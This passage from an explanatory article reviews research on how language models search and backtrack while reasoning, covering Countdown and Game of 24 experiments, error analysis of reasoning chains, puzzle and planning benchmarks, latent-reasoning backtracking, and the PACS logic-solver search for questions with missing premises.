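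The direct model also depended on the checker. When a majority vote among its solutions replaced the check, it did no better than with a single attempt. The program can't check answers to most mathematics problems, so the direct model would probably lose much of the advantage it had on Countdown. The backtracking model compares each result with the target in its own text, so it depends less on an external checker.

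### What reinforcement learning did to each model

Qin and colleagues then continued training both Countdown models with GRPO on the same puzzles, rewarding correct solutions, and the two models changed in opposite ways.

The backtracking model improved at every budget. With 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the program it had originally imitated. The puzzles it solved with few mistakes now overlapped less with the program's, so it had found a different way to search. Because the reward depended only on the result, the model no longer had to reproduce the program's unnecessary steps.

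After training, the direct model solved just over 40% of the puzzles on its first attempt, a large improvement. None of the researchers' hand-written search strategies was as accurate with so little text. However, the model could already solve these puzzles in at least one of 64 attempts before training. Training made those solutions more likely, but it also made the model's attempts so similar that best-of-N, which depends on variety, gained little from further ones.

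The experiment supports training models to backtrack if reinforcement learning will follow, and R1's development fits this pattern. But the evidence comes from two games and models thousands of times smaller than R1. Qin and colleagues suggest testing programming and mathematics next.

### Dead ends in a real model's chain

When a model rejects a branch in its chain of thought, the branch stays in the text. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the tree of branches implicit in chains written by Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. A language model labels what each step does, such as deriving a result, checking one or rejecting an idea. An ordinary program then assembles the tree and determines whether each branch could still have led to a solution.

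The tasks were logic puzzles, planning problems and the Game of 24. In the Game of 24, the tree is wide and shallow because the model tries one combination after another from the four starting numbers. In a typical failed chain, the model repeatedly checks the same results, returns to combinations it has already rejected, and then settles on an answer based on an impossible calculation, sometimes after writing a correct solution.

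The table gives the effect of five kinds of mistake across the three tasks. The last column compares chains of the same length on the same task. A value of 2 means the odds of a wrong answer are twice as high when the mistake occurs.

| Mistake | Typical share of the chain spent on its consequences | Odds of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Building on an idea it had rejected | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| Leaving a branch that could still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
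| Rejecting a good branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Deriving something its own results rule out | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| Giving a final answer that contradicts its results or the task | 4.9% | 10.12 |

When the model wrongly drops a good branch, it wastes a lot of text, but this hardly affects the answer because the model usually returns to the branch or finds another way. The same kind of error did more harm in the Tree of Thoughts crosswords, where the program dropped the whole branch. The mistakes that lead to wrong answers are those the model's own checking seldom catches.

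The figures for abandoned branches are rough. Human experts agreed with only 32% of the steps that the method flagged as leaving a good branch, compared with 78% of those it flagged as unsupported deductions. Simpler detectors that look for words such as "alternatively" are no better. About half of the switches they flag leave a branch that was already hopeless, so training a model to avoid such words would also discourage useful backtracking.

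### Reasoning models on search puzzles

In June 2025, Rahman and Mishra tested three reasoning models on the Game of 24 (*A Fragile Number Sense*). They didn't let the models write code, which would have solved the puzzles by trying every combination.

| Model | 25 easier puzzles | 25 harder puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% | 76% |
| OpenAI o3 | 85% | 22% | 54% |
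| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% | 47% |

The most common mistake was concluding that a puzzle had no solution. After doing this once, the models were more likely to do it again on later puzzles. On the harder set, they sometimes got stuck in endless chains of reasoning and made more arithmetic errors.

The study gave each model 25 puzzles in one message and then 25 more in the same conversation. This probably lowered the scores, and it explains how one wrong conclusion could spread to the next puzzle. GPT-4 with Tree of Thoughts worked on one puzzle at a time, so its 74% isn't comparable. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better, solving 99.2% of the puzzles in the collection that Li and colleagues also used for *ARBOR*. The *MIRAGE* method can prompt the model to approach a problem from several perspectives, but it used only 1.13 perspectives per puzzle on average. This result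 comes from a single run, but a gap this large suggests that the setup matters at least as much as the model.

Researchers have therefore moved to harder puzzles. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses Countdown with six numbers, for which one bound on the number of possible states is more than 5,400 times larger than for the Game of 24. Its training texts mark each return to an earlier state with a "BACK" step. They come from a variant of A*, so the model learns from a search that is better guided than plain depth-first search.

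*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on 20 kinds of grid puzzle similar to Sudoku. Models from before late 2024 solved almost none of them, and o3 solved 3.0% in early 2025. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.3% of 300 puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.0%. Newer models probably do better.

On some planning tasks, a model can now match specialized search programs without a separate program to keep track of its search tree. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning tasks in the style of an international competition and checked every solution with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with arbitrary ones, the model did worse but remained competitive with the best planners.

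Companies usually hide the full chains of thought of their strongest models, so outsiders can't follow the search or count how many chains may have run in parallel. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra branches less and is more direct than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8. A model that picks a good path early has less to undo. It may also work out some steps without writing them, as Qin and colleagues' improved Countdown model did.

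### Backtracking without written steps

Some experimental models do most of their reasoning without words. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly runs the same group of layers over its internal state before it writes anything. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so a program can read off the answer the model would give after each repetition.

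Cui and Ye gave a model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and tracked the probability of each option over 30 repetitions. On a question about what starfish are, the four probabilities were about equal at first. Then "fish" became the most probable option, and finally the model switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer.

Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three repetitions in a row, another later did the same, and the second was the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases, and in 72% of those the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. They compare the 72% with a 25% chance level, but their shares for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so the right comparison is probably 33%, which is still far lower. The model also kept switching between options for 54% more repetitions when the wrong options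 were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in the rest, which Cui and Ye take as evidence that revising helps. But the two groups contain different questions, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the model is prevented from revising. The model switched to the correct answer in only 52% of the cases with backtracking. The process they observed is also simpler than the searches above. The model shifts probability among four given options, and there is no sign that it returns to an earlier state and builds a new solution from there. They note that larger models and open-ended tasks remain untested.

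### An outside search with a smaller model

In *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026) found that search programs are still needed for questions with missing premises, though the results for R1 and the newer models might suggest otherwise. One of their examples is whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. The answer depends on unstated beliefs, which can differ among reasonable people, and the aim is to find the answer most people would give.

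Their method, PACS, combines a language model with a logic solver, a program that determines what follows from a set of statements:

1. The language model translates the question and its premises into logic.
2. It proposes several commonsense statements that could be added.
3. The solver checks whether the question now has a definite answer. If it does, the program saves the path.
4. Otherwise, the program scores the candidates, keeps the best few and returns to step 2.
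5. When the search reaches its limit, the program takes a majority vote among all the saved paths.

The score in step 4 is

M × (v − b) + 1

where M is the number of ways the facts could still turn out, v is the number of variables in the problem, and b is the number already settled. Lower is better. A statement that leaves four possibilities and two open variables scores 9, and one that leaves two possibilities and one open variable scores 3, so the search prefers the second. It thereby favors statements that bring the question closer to an answer over ones that are merely true.

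The thinking model in the comparison was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. It answered by a vote among several chains. The Llama models don't reason at length before answering. FOLIO is a set of logic questions in which human annotators removed some of the connections, for example by replacing "professor" with "teacher" in some places. QUAIL tests reading comprehension.

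| Method | FOLIO | QUAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, one chain of thought | 73% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, vote among 20 chains | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, another beam search | 78% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, PACS | 88% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, PACS | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, vote among several chains | 82% | 80% |

With PACS, the 70B model beat the thinking model by six points on FOLIO and four on QUAIL, and the 8B model tied with it. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the lead on QUAIL is uncertain. The 11-point gain on FOLIO over a vote among the same model's chains is much clearer.

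The search probably isn't the only reason for the gain. PACS has a logic solver, which the thinking model lacked, and the edited FOLIO questions have the kind of gap PACS was designed to fill. The other beam search, which has no solver, came within two points of PACS on QUAIL but trailed it by ten on FOLIO. Part of the advantage comes from keeping varied paths. With Llama 3 8B on FOLIO, PACS found no path to the correct answer on 3% of the questions, compared with 6% for 20 independent chains and 16% for the other beam search.

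Cotnareanu and colleagues didn't run PACS with a thinking model because, they say, such models tend to sketch the whole argument at once, without clear steps, which makes a search over steps hard to apply. Accuracy dropped when Park and colleagues used beam search on the R1-trained models, which points to the same difficulty. A thinking model could still call the logic solver as a tool within its own chain, and testing that would show how much of the advantage comes from the search.
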